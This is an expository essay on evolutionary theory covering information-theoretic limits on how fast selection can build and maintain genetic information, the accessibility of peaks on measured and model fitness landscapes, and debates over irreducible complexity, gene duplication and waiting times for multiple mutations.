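Selection can add one bit of information per generation if each pair has four offspring, and three bits if each pair has sixteen. These bits are shared among all the organs and behaviours under selection. Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation. The human brain expanded over two million years, or about 100,000 generations of 20 years, so this would allow less than 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) of new design.

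His limit can fail over short periods. If moles had lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, and the other genes needed to build eyes had survived, switching that gene back could restore the eyes almost at once. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a page on a personal website, adds that sperm compete before any offspring exist, so genes can spread without any organism dying. But this applies only to genes that affect the sperm themselves.

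The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each with a good or a bad setting, and fitness is the number of good settings. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. According to the abstract that Worden quotes, the whole population gains up to roughly one bit per generation without recombination, and can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

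Sexual and asexual populations differ in how they replace the variation that selection uses up. If a random genome has G settings, each equally likely to be good or bad, the number of good settings averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Discarding the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.4√G, or about 4,000 good settings if G is 10^8. In an asexual population, the survivors' offspring differ from their parents only by new mutations, most of which are harmful in a well-adapted genome. Recombination produces new variation from the parents' existing genes without lowering the average, so the next round of selection can make a similar gain.

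Worden objects, with some justification, that MacKay never defined information properly. A genome with 50.004% good settings has 4,000 more good ones than a random genome, but contains only about half a bit of information about which settings are good. Each additional good setting adds more information as the genome improves. When three quarters of the settings are good, one more adds about 1.6 bits. The population goes from random genomes to nearly perfect ones, a gain of G bits, in two or three times √G generations. So MacKay's rate of order √G bits per generation also holds under a strict definition, though as an average over the whole process.

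Worden also objects that fitness does not work like a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme, so if one fails completely the others are useless. This is a good reason not to apply MacKay's rate to the construction of a new protein or organ, but a much weaker reason not to apply it to small improvements in parts that already work. Even if the effects of different enzymes multiply, an individual with more of the better versions will usually still rank higher, and MacKay's form of selection depends only on rank. MacKay's model also starts with both versions of every gene available, whereas a real population may have to wait for the good ones to arise.

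### How population size changes the limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound that explains why the earlier limits were too strict. Imagine that the same population evolves many times from the same starting point. Mutation and drift lead to different outcomes, and selection makes some outcomes more common than they would otherwise be. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without it, the information due to selection is

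$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

If selection always produces the same n DNA letters and leaves the rest random, D is 2n bits, because each letter is one of four possibilities. The outcome can be the genetic makeup of the population, the genome of a random member, or that member's phenotype. The population always contains at least as much information as the genome, and the genome at least as much as the phenotype, so a limit on the population's information applies to all three over the long run.

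The cost in their bound is a measure of how much fitness varies:

$$C = \sum_g x_g\,w_g \log_2 w_g$$

Here x_g is the fraction of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness divided by the population average. The formula gives zero if all genotypes are equally fit, one bit if half the population has all the offspring, and only about 0.00002 bits if half the population has a 1% advantage over the other half. *Information Geometry 16* gives a related result for competing types of replicator: the square of the speed at which the mix of types changes, measured in units of information, equals the variance of their fitness.

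The information gained in one generation satisfies

$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle$$

where N is the population size, the angle brackets denote an average, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on the choice of both parents. The factor N appears because producing the next generation involves choosing a parent N times (or 2N times with two parents each), and selection can influence every choice. If the worse half of the population dies childless, the ceiling is N bits per generation for an asexual population and 2N for a sexual one, where the older arguments gave one.

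How close a population comes to the ceiling depends on the strength of selection. In a population of 100, a new mutation with one carrier has a 1% chance of fixation by drift. If selection lets only the carrier reproduce, fixation is certain. This gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, so the gain is one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection raises the mutation's chance only slightly above 1% and gains a tiny fraction of a bit, but the cost is smaller still. As selection becomes weaker, the gain per unit of cost approaches N bits, which is 100 here.

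Strong selection is less efficient because much of the variation in fitness goes into making the mutation spread faster. A mutation that has spread to everyone contains the same amount of information whether it took 10 generations or 200. Kimura and Worden left drift out of their calculations, so they missed the more efficient gains that come from slightly changing the odds of what drift would do anyway.

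Hledík and colleagues calculate that, with an effective population of 10,000 and an average selection cost of 0.03, the bound would allow a sexual species to accumulate 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the most that the human genome could hold. They think it unlikely that anything like this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong, and selection that changes direction reverses its earlier effects.

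### How much information selection can maintain

Mutation continually damages what selection has built. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that this limits the length of a genome. If each letter has a probability μ of a copying error, a genome of L letters copies perfectly with probability of about e^(−μL). Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, gives the case where half of each generation survives. Selection can then keep the population nearly free of errors only if more than half of the copies are perfect, which requires

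$$L < \frac{\ln 2}{\mu}$$

Beyond this error threshold, mistakes accumulate faster than selection can remove them. If an early self-copying molecule made one error per 100 letters, selection could keep only about 69 letters accurate. A longer molecule might have copied itself better, but it could not have persisted at that error rate.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate a similar bound for mammals. He began with a rule that biologists sometimes summarise as "one mutation, one death". A harmful mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 can spread to about 10,000 individuals before it kills one, so a mild mutation eventually causes as many deaths as a severe one. He assumed that selection in mammals supplies about one bit per generation. With an error rate of 10^-8 per letter, he concluded that selection could protect at most 10^8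 meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that copying and rearranging existing DNA could create many useful letters from a few selected bits. Yudkowsky agreed that his speed limit did not restrict how many letters changed, but replied that copying errors still affect every useful letter. Aaronson then pointed out that a genome could in principle use an error-correcting code, in which intact parts make up for damaged ones, though he doubted that evolution had produced one.

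Yudkowsky's own simulation contradicted his calculation. Each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the population survived. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the population maintained about 20 bits, where his argument predicted 10. Another commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the information it could support grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note to the post saying that his calculation had failed and advising readers not to cite it. He still thought some limit existed, because species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

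A summary on the forum LessWrong identifies the mistake. Even if each mutation causes one death, each death can remove many mutations. Wei Dai illustrated this with two parents who each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Recombination might give two of their four children 110 good genes and the other two 90. If the two with 90 die, the survivors each have ten fewer bad genes than their parents did.

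The inverse square follows from the same √ rule as MacKay's result. In a genome of L letters with an error rate of μ per letter, mutation damages about μL letters each generation. With recombination, selection can repair on the order of √L. The two balance when L is around 1/μ². For an error rate of 10^-8, this is 10^16 letters, millions of times the three billion in the human genome.

The human genome may exceed Yudkowsky's bound. Hledík and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that selection constrains 8.2% of it, or about 250 million letters, compared with his maximum of 100 million. Yudkowsky offered the finding that humans have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes as confirmation of his bound, but it is also compatible with a much higher limit.

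Watkins defines the capacity of selection with a thought experiment. A geneticist in prison can communicate with a colleague only by breeding fruit flies. Over many generations, she chooses which flies reproduce. She then releases the flies, and her colleague catches one and reads its genome. The capacity is the length of the longest message she can reliably send this way, which is the most information that selection can put into a single fly.

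For asexual organisms, the limit is on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is. A breeder can do no better than start each generation from the single fittest individual, and the best of N offspring is only slightly better than the best of N/10, so increasing the population adds very little. With recombination, the limit is on the order of 1/μ² bits if the population is larger than about 1/(4μ). For μ = 0.001, Watkins's formula gives about 115,000 bits for a large sexual population, while the limit for an asexual population of 500 is on the order of 6,000 bits.

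The sexual limit requires a genome so long that selection barely affects each letter. The correct letter at each position is only slightly more common than the alternative, but these small excesses add up over very many positions. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code, because no single error does much damage. Aaronson's loophole may therefore exist without any special machinery for correcting errors.

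Hledík and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulated population of only 40 individuals. Each had 1,000 genes with a good and a bad version, and recombination shuffled them freely. A good version increased fitness by 1%, which is too little for selection to control any single gene in so small a population. About half the versions were good at the start, and around 67% were good at equilibrium, when selection was maintaining 88 bits of information. Without selection, a genome that good would be about as unlikely as tossing 88 heads in a row. Maintaining this information took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation, and the result came close to the theoretical maximum for weak selection.

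Each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit, so examining one gene at a time would have revealed little sign of selection. The drift barrier therefore limits how precisely selection can control an individual gene, but many genes below the barrier can together keep a trait far from where drift would leave it. Genetic studies of human populations suggest that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

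In further simulations with 10,000 genes, populations without recombination maintained less information at every level of cost. Even with recombination, very strong selection did worse than moderate selection because it eliminated useful variants that happened to be in otherwise unfit individuals.

In theory, weak selection with recombination can maintain about N/μ bits per unit of cost. With an effective population (N) of 10,000 and an error rate (μ) of 10^-8, this is 10^12 bits. The human genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, so its length is the tighter limit. Strong selection, genes close together and genes whose effects depend on one another all reduce the amount selection can maintain, but nobody yet knows by how much in a real organism.

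## Which uphill paths exist on fitness landscapes

The formulas for the speed of selection mostly treat a mutation's advantage as fixed. In real genes, the advantage often depends on which other mutations are present, which biologists call epistasis. Epistasis can block the route to a better design even when every mutation on the route is available. The population then stays on one of the lower peaks that Wright pictured. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) quotes a passage in which he expected there to be innumerable higher peaks.

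### Pairs of mutations that block each other

In this example, no member of the population has either of two mutations, A and B. The table gives the fitness of all four possible genotypes in three cases.

| Type of epistasis | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Orders in which every step helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude: each always helps, but by different amounts | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 | A then B, or B then A |
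| Sign: B harms unless A is present | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.05 | A then B |
| Reciprocal sign: each harms alone, but both together help | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.05 | None |

An accessible path is a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. Under reciprocal sign epistasis, two mutations each lower fitness alone but raise it together, so neither direct path to the double mutant is accessible. The original genotype and the double mutant are both local peaks, and selection keeps the population at the original genotype, which is the lower peak.

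A small population can still cross a fitness valley by chance. Among 100 bacteria, the standard formula gives mutation A about a 1 in 1,300 chance of reaching fixation despite its 2% disadvantage. If A did reach fixation, B would then be an improvement. Among 1,000 bacteria, A's chance of fixation is practically zero.

Given enough time, a double mutant can also appear and spread in a very large population. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) discusses this process as stochastic tunnelling. In a population of 100 million with an error rate of 10^-9 per letter, only about eight individuals carry A or B alone at any time, and a successful double mutant takes around a billion generations to appear. At an error rate of 10^-5, typical of RNA viruses, it takes about a dozen generations.

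Recombination speeds a population's climb towards a nearby peak, but then tends to keep the population there. The first individual with both A and B has to mate with one that has neither, and some of their children inherit only one of the two.

In 2011 Frank Poelwijk and colleagues proved that a landscape with several peaks must have at least one pair of mutations that shows reciprocal sign epistasis. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) proves a closely related theorem, and its argument also explains this one. The argument follows a walk from one peak to another that changes only the letters in which they differ, where each step is the change that leaves fitness highest. The first step goes down because the walk starts on a peak, and some later step must go up because it ends on one. If the first step up is swapped with the step down just before it,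 the genotype in between cannot be fitter than the one on the original walk, because that step already left fitness as high as possible. Both orders therefore pass through a dip, so the two mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis. Later work showed that a landscape with n peaks needs at least n − 1 such pairs.

### Detours through extra dimensions

A reciprocal pair is necessary for a second peak but does not guarantee one. Add a third mutation, C, to the example:

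| | Neither A nor B | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| With C | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The population can now gain C, then A, then B, and finally lose C. Its fitness rises at every step, from 1.00 to 1.01, 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05. This route takes four mutations instead of two, but the original genotype is no longer a peak, and the landscape has only one. When C is absent, A and B still each lower fitness unless the other is present.

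Every additional position in a gene adds another direction in which such a detour may exist, and so does every additional letter possible at the same position. If changing G to A is harmful, changing G to T and then T to A may not be. Srivastava and colleagues mention an extreme result: a landscape with very many positions can have a single peak even though almost any two mutations, on almost any background, form a reciprocal pair. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) likewise finds that landscapes with similar proportions of reciprocal pairs can differ greatly in their number of peaks.

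### Three model landscapes

Nobody can measure the landscape of a whole gene, so theorists study artificial ones. Three models are especially common:

| Model | How it assigns fitness | Uphill paths to a high peak from far away |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random ("House of Cards") | Every genotype gets an independent random value | Usually exist, if the starting fitness is low enough |
| NK | Each position makes a random contribution that depends on its own letter and on the letters at K other positions | Almost never exist in long sequences, if K is small |
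| Rough Mount Fuji | Every genotype gets a random value plus a bonus for closeness to one reference genotype | Very likely to exist, if the peak is the reference genotype |

The fully random model has the most peaks of the three. A DNA sequence of L letters has 3L neighbours, so the chance that it is fitter than all of them is 1/(3L + 1). For a gene of 1,000 letters, that is 1 in 3,001. Pahujani and Krug (2025) point out in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* that this agrees with Fisher's argument that peaks are rare when there are many directions to move in. But there are about 10^602 possible sequences of that length, so the model still has more than 10^598 peaks.

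Uphill paths survive in this model because there are so many orders in which to try the mutations. Suppose the start is the least fit genotype, the destination is the fittest, and they differ by d mutations. There are d! possible orders, each passing through d − 1 intermediate genotypes. The chance that random fitness values happen to rise all the way along one of these paths is 1/(d − 1)!, so the average number of accessible direct paths is

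$$\frac{d!}{(d-1)!} = d$$

If only 90% of genotypes have a fitness between those of the start and the destination, the average number of direct uphill paths is d × 0.9^(d−1), where d is the number of mutations separating the two. For 100 mutations, this is about 0.003, so direct paths hardly ever exist. If detours are allowed, an uphill path goes from very unlikely to almost certain once the fitness gap between the start and the destination passes a threshold. Daniel Oros and Joachim Krug calculated in 2026 that in long DNA sequences with random fitness, the average peak can be reached by uphill paths from about 52.8% of all genotypes.

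In the NK model with small K, there are far fewer peaks than on a fully random landscape, but long uphill paths are blocked. A simple example has 100 positions, with two possible letters at each, divided into 50 pairs. Each position interacts only with its partner. Each pair has a one in three chance of being reciprocal, and changes elsewhere in the genome cannot alter this because no other position affects the pair. The average number of peaks is (4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million, compared with about 10^28 on a fully random landscape of the same size. The genotype that differs from the highest peak at every position has an uphill path to it only if no pair is reciprocal, and the chance of that is (2/3)^50, less than two in a billion.

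*Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2014) analyses the Rough Mount Fuji model, which combines random fitness values with an overall slope up towards a reference genotype. In long sequences, even a slight slope makes the reference genotype accessible with high probability, although many other peaks remain.

Whether a population can reach a peak depends more on how mutations affect each other's fitness effects (epistasis) than on the number of peaks. If each mutation becomes less beneficial or more harmful as other mutations are added, every direct path to a peak from the genotype with none of that peak's mutations is uphill at every step. Each mutation in the peak genotype is beneficial there, because removing it lowers fitness. It is at least as beneficial when fewer of the others are present, so the population can add the mutations in any order.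 Experiments often find a pattern of this kind, which biologists call diminishing returns.

Within a single family of models, however, populations do tend to reach high peaks less often when there are more peaks. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, simulated adaptive walks, in which a population moves to a fitter neighbour at each step until it reaches a peak. In Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, making the random part twenty times larger reduced the share of walks that ended on one of the highest 14% of peaks from 96.3% to 26.4%. The number of peaks is a poor predictor of how often walks reach high peaks mainly when one compares landscapes with different kinds of structure.

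### Landscapes that biologists have measured

In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues published the first well-known test of how many paths are open in a real gene. They studied five mutations in an *E. coli* gene that together give strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. As *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* describes, they built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance of each. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Only one of the mutations increased resistance in all 16 combinations of the other four. Epistasis closed 85% of the direct paths, but evolution needs only one open path to reach the combination of all five mutations.

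In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) worked on a far larger scale. They varied nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. These letters encode three neighbouring amino acids in the pocket where the enzyme binds its target, and they have 4^9, or 262,144, possible combinations. A substitute gene kept cells with broken enzymes alive until the test, when the researchers switched it off. They then grew six parallel cultures in trimethoprim for 14 hours, sequenced the variants before and after, and measured each variant's fitness by its change in frequency.

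Papkou and colleagues obtained data for 261,382 variants, about 93% of which appeared to have a non-functional enzyme. They analysed a connected network of 135,178 genotypes, made up of nearly all the working variants and their neighbours. The network had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the natural gene. Yet 76.5% of a million simulated adaptive walks ended on one of 74 high peaks, where resistance was at least a hundred times that of the natural gene. In simulations with competing mutations and realistic population sizes, the figure was 73.1%, and most of the populations that reached a high peak took fewer than 10,000 generations.

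The share of shortest paths to a high peak that were accessible fell with distance, from 86% at two mutations away to 21% at five and 1% at nine. But there were so many paths that an average variant still had about 1,200 accessible shortest paths to high peaks, compared with only two to low ones. Detours mattered little here, as the shortest accessible path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct path had been open.

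Part of the explanation is specific to this enzyme. All the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the middle position, and 78% of walks began by acquiring one of them. The DNA triplets for the two are similar, so a population can switch between them easily. High peaks might be harder to reach in a different part of the enzyme. However, *How far can you go?* mentions another study of dihydrofolate reductase, by D'Costa and colleagues, that also found extensive epistasis and a highest peak accessible from most starting sequences.

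Li and Zhang dispute how rugged the landscape was. Papkou and colleagues considered 514 peaks similar to what a completely random landscape would have. When Li and Zhang shuffled the measured fitness values among the genotypes, they got an average of 5,913 peaks, or 1,487 if they shuffled only the working variants. On either count the real landscape is much smoother than a random one, which makes the high success rate less surprising. Li and Zhang also examined five other measured landscapes, including a yeast gene, a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone and part of the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Across all six, the proportion of walks that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. Every rate was higher than the 14% expected from picking peaks at random, but they varied too much for three quarters to be a general rule.

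*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2024) found a weaker version of the same pattern. TetR is a protein that switches off nearby genes by binding to a short stretch of DNA, called a binding site. The researchers varied eight letters of this site and put it next to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that cells glowed less when TetR bound more strongly. They then sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced their binding sites. The landscape had 17,765 genotypes and 2,092 peaks, but only 58 of the peaks (3%) repressed the gene more strongly than the natural site. About 20% of simulated walks reached one of those 58.

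This experiment measured repression, which is not always the same as fitness. A bacterium that represses its resistance genes too strongly may respond too slowly when the antibiotic arrives. The data also cover only 27% of the 65,536 possible sites and, on average, about eight of a genotype's 24 neighbours. A genotype can therefore look like a peak because its stronger neighbours are missing. In a fully random landscape, one genotype in 25 is a peak, but one in nine would look like a peak if only eight of its neighbours were measured. Westmann and colleagues argue that missing data did not distort their results much, since strong and weak sites were about equally likely to have unmeasured neighbours. This is good evidence that strong sites were not sampled differently, but it doesn't remove the false peaks, so the true number of peaks per genotype is probably lower than the measured number.

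### Why a large basin does not guarantee arrival

The adaptive basin of a peak is the set of genotypes from which at least one accessible path leads to it. In the dihydrofolate reductase landscape, which has 74 high peaks, the median basin of a high peak contained 69% of all genotypes. The basins overlap so much that 47.5% of genotypes had access to all 74. A population can start in many basins but ends on only one peak, so the size of a basin is not the chance of reaching its peak. Which high peak a population reached was largely a matter of luck. A thousand walks from the same genotype typically ended on about 30 different high peaks.

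A genotype counts as part of a peak's basin even if only one of a thousand uphill paths from it leads to that peak. The path a population follows depends on which helpful mutation arises and spreads first. On a fully random landscape, each step to a fitter neighbour roughly halves the number of genotypes that are fitter still, so a walk usually gets stuck after a few steps, even if a longer path would have led to a higher peak. So the average basin can contain 52.8% of genotypes in Oros and Krug's calculation, while only about 25% of Li and Zhang's walks on random landscapes reached the top 14% of peaks. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, note that such walks still end on peaks of unusually high fitness, and that a walk does better if it always takes the largest available improvement.

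Higher peaks had larger basins in every landscape that Li and Zhang examined, including those where few walks reached a high peak. In Rough Mount Fuji landscapes that Srivastava and other colleagues simulated in 2023, allowing more letters at each position created more accessible paths to the highest peak but reduced the chance of reaching it, because it created even more paths to other places. An uphill path can also be too long to finish in any realistic time, even on a landscape with a single peak.

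For these reasons, Srivastava and colleagues propose judging a landscape by where populations actually end up. Their measure is

$$R = 1 - \sum_{\text{peaks}} P \times h$$

where P is the chance of reaching a peak and h is its fitness as a proportion of the highest peak's. If 80% of populations reach the highest peak and the rest reach one half as high, R is 1 − (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.1. In their simulations, neither the number of peaks nor the size of the highest peak's basin predicted R well for most kinds of landscape. The disadvantage is that one has to simulate evolution on the landscape to find R, so it describes success without explaining it.

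### When the environment changes the map

A fitness landscape depends on the environment, so a path that is closed in one environment may be open in another. Suppose mutations A and B form the reciprocal pair from the first example, but A alone becomes beneficial during a drought and spreads through the whole population. When the rains return, the population's fitness is 0.98. It can then lose A and return to 1.00, or gain B and rise to the higher peak at 1.05. If the two changes are rare and equally likely to arise, B has a nearly four in five chance of spreading first because its advantage is larger.

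*Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* describes experiments in which the resistance enzyme CTX-M could evolve the highest level of resistance only when two antibiotics, cefotaxime and ceftazidime, were present together. A change of drug can also affect equally successful populations differently. In the dihydrofolate reductase landscape, the variants at some high peaks also resist a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, but at least one does not. How well a population survived the modified drug would therefore depend on which peak it had happened to climb.

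Changing conditions do not always help, since they can close a path when a population is partway along it. Other species add to the problem by altering the landscape as they evolve. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that no general theory yet covers how interactions among members of the same species change its landscape.

### How little of the space anyone has measured

The gene for dihydrofolate reductase in *E. coli* has 480 letters, which allow about 10^289 sequences. The largest of these experiments varied nine of those letters and left the other 471 as they had evolved. The researchers chose positions where resistance mutations often appear, and Weinreich's group likewise chose five mutations because they were so effective together. Such experiments show how selection can improve or repair a working gene, but they provide much less evidence about how the gene arose. Some surveys are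 larger. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* covers more than 30,000 binding sites for each of three proteins. But these surveys still cover short stretches of DNA that bind proteins already in use.

Because these samples are small, they can make uphill paths seem rarer or more common than they are. Most of the gene is held fixed, which rules out detours through other positions, so a peak in the sample may not be a peak in the whole gene. But uphill paths may be more common in a sample taken near a working gene than in the rest of the space, where most sequences may do nothing that selection could improve.

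In *Experimental Rugged Fitness Landscape in Protein Sequence Space*, Hayashi, Aita and colleagues (2006) studied a virus that needs a particular coat protein to infect bacteria. They replaced part of that protein with a random chain of 139 amino acids. After 20 rounds of random substitution and selection, the virus was about 17,000 times more infectious. So at least one random sequence could be improved greatly by small steps. But the rest of the virus already worked, and the experiment followed only one starting sequence, so it can't show how often random sequences have an uphill path.

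## How interdependent parts are built without foresight

Many biological structures seem to pose the same problem as two mutations that help only together, but on a larger scale. Blood clotting depends on a chain of proteins that activate one another, and the bacterial flagellum needs more than twenty kinds of protein. If such a structure works only when all its parts are present, it is hard to see why selection would have kept the first few.

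### Irreducible complexity

The biochemist Michael Behe turned this problem into an argument for intelligent design in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996). In *Reply to My Critics* (2001), he calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched parts that contribute to its basic function, and removing any one of them stops it working. His example is a mousetrap, which catches nothing without its spring, hammer or platform. Behe accepts that species descend from common ancestors, but he argues that selection could not have assembled certain molecular systems, because a precursor with a part missing would have had no function for selection to preserve.

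In the early 20th century, the geneticist H. J. Muller described how parts that depend on each other can evolve step by step, and Orr used his explanation in a review of Behe's book. Part A does some job badly. Part B then appears and helps, although A can work without it. Later A changes in a way that makes it depend on B. Both parts are now essential, yet every step was an improvement when it happened. Orr's example was the lung, which at first only let animals explore dry land and became indispensable once their bodies had adapted to living there.

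Behe objects that his definition concerns a single system, whereas a lung is an organ containing many molecular systems. This is a fair complaint about the example, but Muller's argument works equally well for two proteins. Behe concedes that the argument exposed an ambiguity in his definition. He had meant only systems that need several parts because of the way they work, not those that use several parts for a task that one could do. Even with that clarification, removing a part from a finished system shows only what depends on it today. When that part first appeared, the other parts may have been different and may have worked without it.

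Behe has a stronger case against some of the experiments his critics cited. Barry Hall deleted the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that splits the sugar lactose, and the bacteria evolved a replacement. The cell biologist Kenneth Miller presented this as the evolution of an irreducibly complex system. But Hall had removed only one component, and he had to add a chemical to switch on the protein that lets lactose into the cell. The replacement evolved from another enzyme that could already split lactose slightly. So the experiment shows selection strengthening a weak ability, which is much less than building a system from nothing.

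### Parts with other uses

A part can be useful before the structure it now belongs to has evolved. The lens of a duck's eye, for example, contains large amounts of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps process sugar in other tissues. The same gene codes for the protein in the lens and in those tissues. No new transparent protein had to evolve for the lens, because a suitable one already existed with another function.

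The flagellum is a weaker example. Some bacteria inject toxins through a molecular syringe whose base closely resembles that of a flagellum. A structure with only some of the flagellum's parts can therefore be useful. But the syringe probably evolved from the flagellum, so it doesn't show what the flagellum's own ancestor did.

Parts can also become interdependent without any improvement. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* discusses the spliceosome, a large assembly of RNA and proteins that cuts unwanted stretches, called introns, out of the RNA copies of genes. The ancestors of these introns could cut themselves out. Suppose a protein happens to bind to such an intron and stabilise its shape. If a mutation then weakens the intron's own structure, the protein compensates, so the mutation does no harm and can spread by drift. Once it has spread, the cell needs the protein. More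 proteins can become necessary in the same way, even though the original RNA could do everything the machine does on its own.

### Spare copies of genes

Mutations sometimes duplicate a whole gene. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno argued that this allows new functions to evolve, because one copy can keep performing the original function while the other accumulates changes that would otherwise be fatal. However, a spare gene is much more likely to stop working than to acquire a new function.

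*A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* gave *E. coli* either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, and put the bacteria through several rounds of mutation and selection. The populations with two copies tolerated mutations better, became more diverse and acquired combinations of key beneficial mutations earlier. But their fluorescence did not evolve any faster, possibly because mutations soon disabled one copy. Duplication alone may therefore not speed up adaptation.

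Selection can protect a spare copy of a gene if the gene already does a little of the new job. *Evolving a new function via gene duplication and divergence* (2012), a post on the weblog The Panda's Thumb, describes this route. An enzyme does its main job well and another job slightly, and then the environment changes so that the minor job becomes valuable. Extra copies of the gene now help because they produce more of the enzyme. Selection therefore keeps them, and the cell never has to carry a useless gene while waiting for a useful mutation. One copy then improves at the new job, and the original can lose its minor activity.

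Two copies of a gene can also split its functions without either gaining a new one. If the gene has two functions, one copy can lose the first and the other copy the second, after which the cell needs both copies. The gene for a protein that helps cells check their chromosomes before dividing has duplicated repeatedly in different lineages, and the copies have split the protein's parts between them in similar ways. *Parallel reorganization of protein function in the spindle checkpoint pathway* (Nguyen Ba, Strome and colleagues, 2017) describes paths to this arrangement that appear neutral in laboratory tests, though the tests could have missed a very small advantage.

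Models that change only one letter at a time leave out mutations such as duplications. In *Innovation in viruses*, Banse, Elena and Beslon (2024) simulated 900 populations of 4,096 virus-like genomes, already well adapted to an environment that never changed. Most populations barely improved, but a few improved in sudden bursts. Some bursts began with a harmful or neutral mutation, and the strongest began with duplications. The mutation rates were very high, as they are in many viruses, so such bursts would presumably be rarer in organisms that copy their DNA more accurately.

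### The dispute over waiting times

Behe and Snoke (2004), in *Simulating evolution by gene duplication of protein features*, tried to calculate how long a protein takes to acquire a feature that needs several changes at once. One such feature is a chemical bridge between two amino acids, which is useless until both are in place. In their model, each change ruins the protein's original function, so it can survive only in a spare copy of the gene, which other mutations can destroy in the meantime. They concluded that even a feature needing only two changes would require a population of about a billion to spread within 100 million generations.

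Michael Lynch, who also proposed the drift-barrier explanation for DNA copying errors, published a reply in 2005. According to Sandwalk's *Waiting for multiple mutations* (2015), a post on the biochemist Larry Moran's weblog, Lynch kept the requirement that only the complete feature pays but changed three assumptions. The first change is neutral, so it can occur before the gene duplicates. Many places in the protein could supply the feature instead of one specified set. Having two working copies also brings a small benefit, because it takes two mutations to disable both. In a population of one million, the waiting times compare as follows:

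| Model | Effect of the first change | Places that could supply the two changes | Generations until the feature spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behe and Snoke | Ruins the original function | 2 | About 10 billion |
| Lynch, few places | Neutral | 2 | About 100 million |
| Lynch, many places | Neutral | 50 | About 1 million |

Having more places to make the change therefore shortens the wait by about as much as all the other differences combined.

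In their response, which Sandwalk quotes, Behe and Snoke attributed all of Lynch's objections to the assumption about the first change. Lynch also objected to other parts of their model. But they conceded that their result ruled out only that model, and that the steps towards such a feature must be "either selected or at least neutral." The remaining disagreement is about how often such steps exist. Lynch cited evidence that most proteins have tens to hundreds of amino acids that can change without disrupting the protein. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process (2022)* reports that most single amino-acid changes alter a protein's performance by less than 1%, and many have no detectable effect. This evidence favours Lynch's assumption as a general starting point, but it can't show whether the changes needed for a particular feature are harmless.

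### Crossing a valley before the first mutation disappears

In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated how long stochastic tunnelling takes. In this process, the second mutation arises while carriers of the first are still rare. In their calculation, N is the population size, μ₀ and μ₁ are the rates of the first and second mutations, and s is the advantage of having both.

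Suppose the first mutation has no effect by itself. Most mutants' lines die out within a few generations, but a line has about a 1/T chance of lasting T generations, and one that does grows to about T individuals. It therefore gives the second mutation roughly T² opportunities to occur. At each opportunity, the chance that the mutation both occurs and goes on to spread is μ₁s. (The chance of spreading is about s here, not 2s, because family sizes vary more in this model.) A line is likely to succeed if T² reaches 1/(μ₁s), and the chance that it lasts that long is √(μ₁s). Since new lines start at a rate of Nμ₀ per generation, the average wait is about

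$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{N\mu_0\sqrt{\mu_1 s}}$$

If the first mutation instead reduces fitness by δ, and δ is much larger than √(μ₁s), its line almost never grows beyond 1/δ individuals. The wait becomes

$$\tau \approx \frac{\delta}{N\mu_0\mu_1 s}$$

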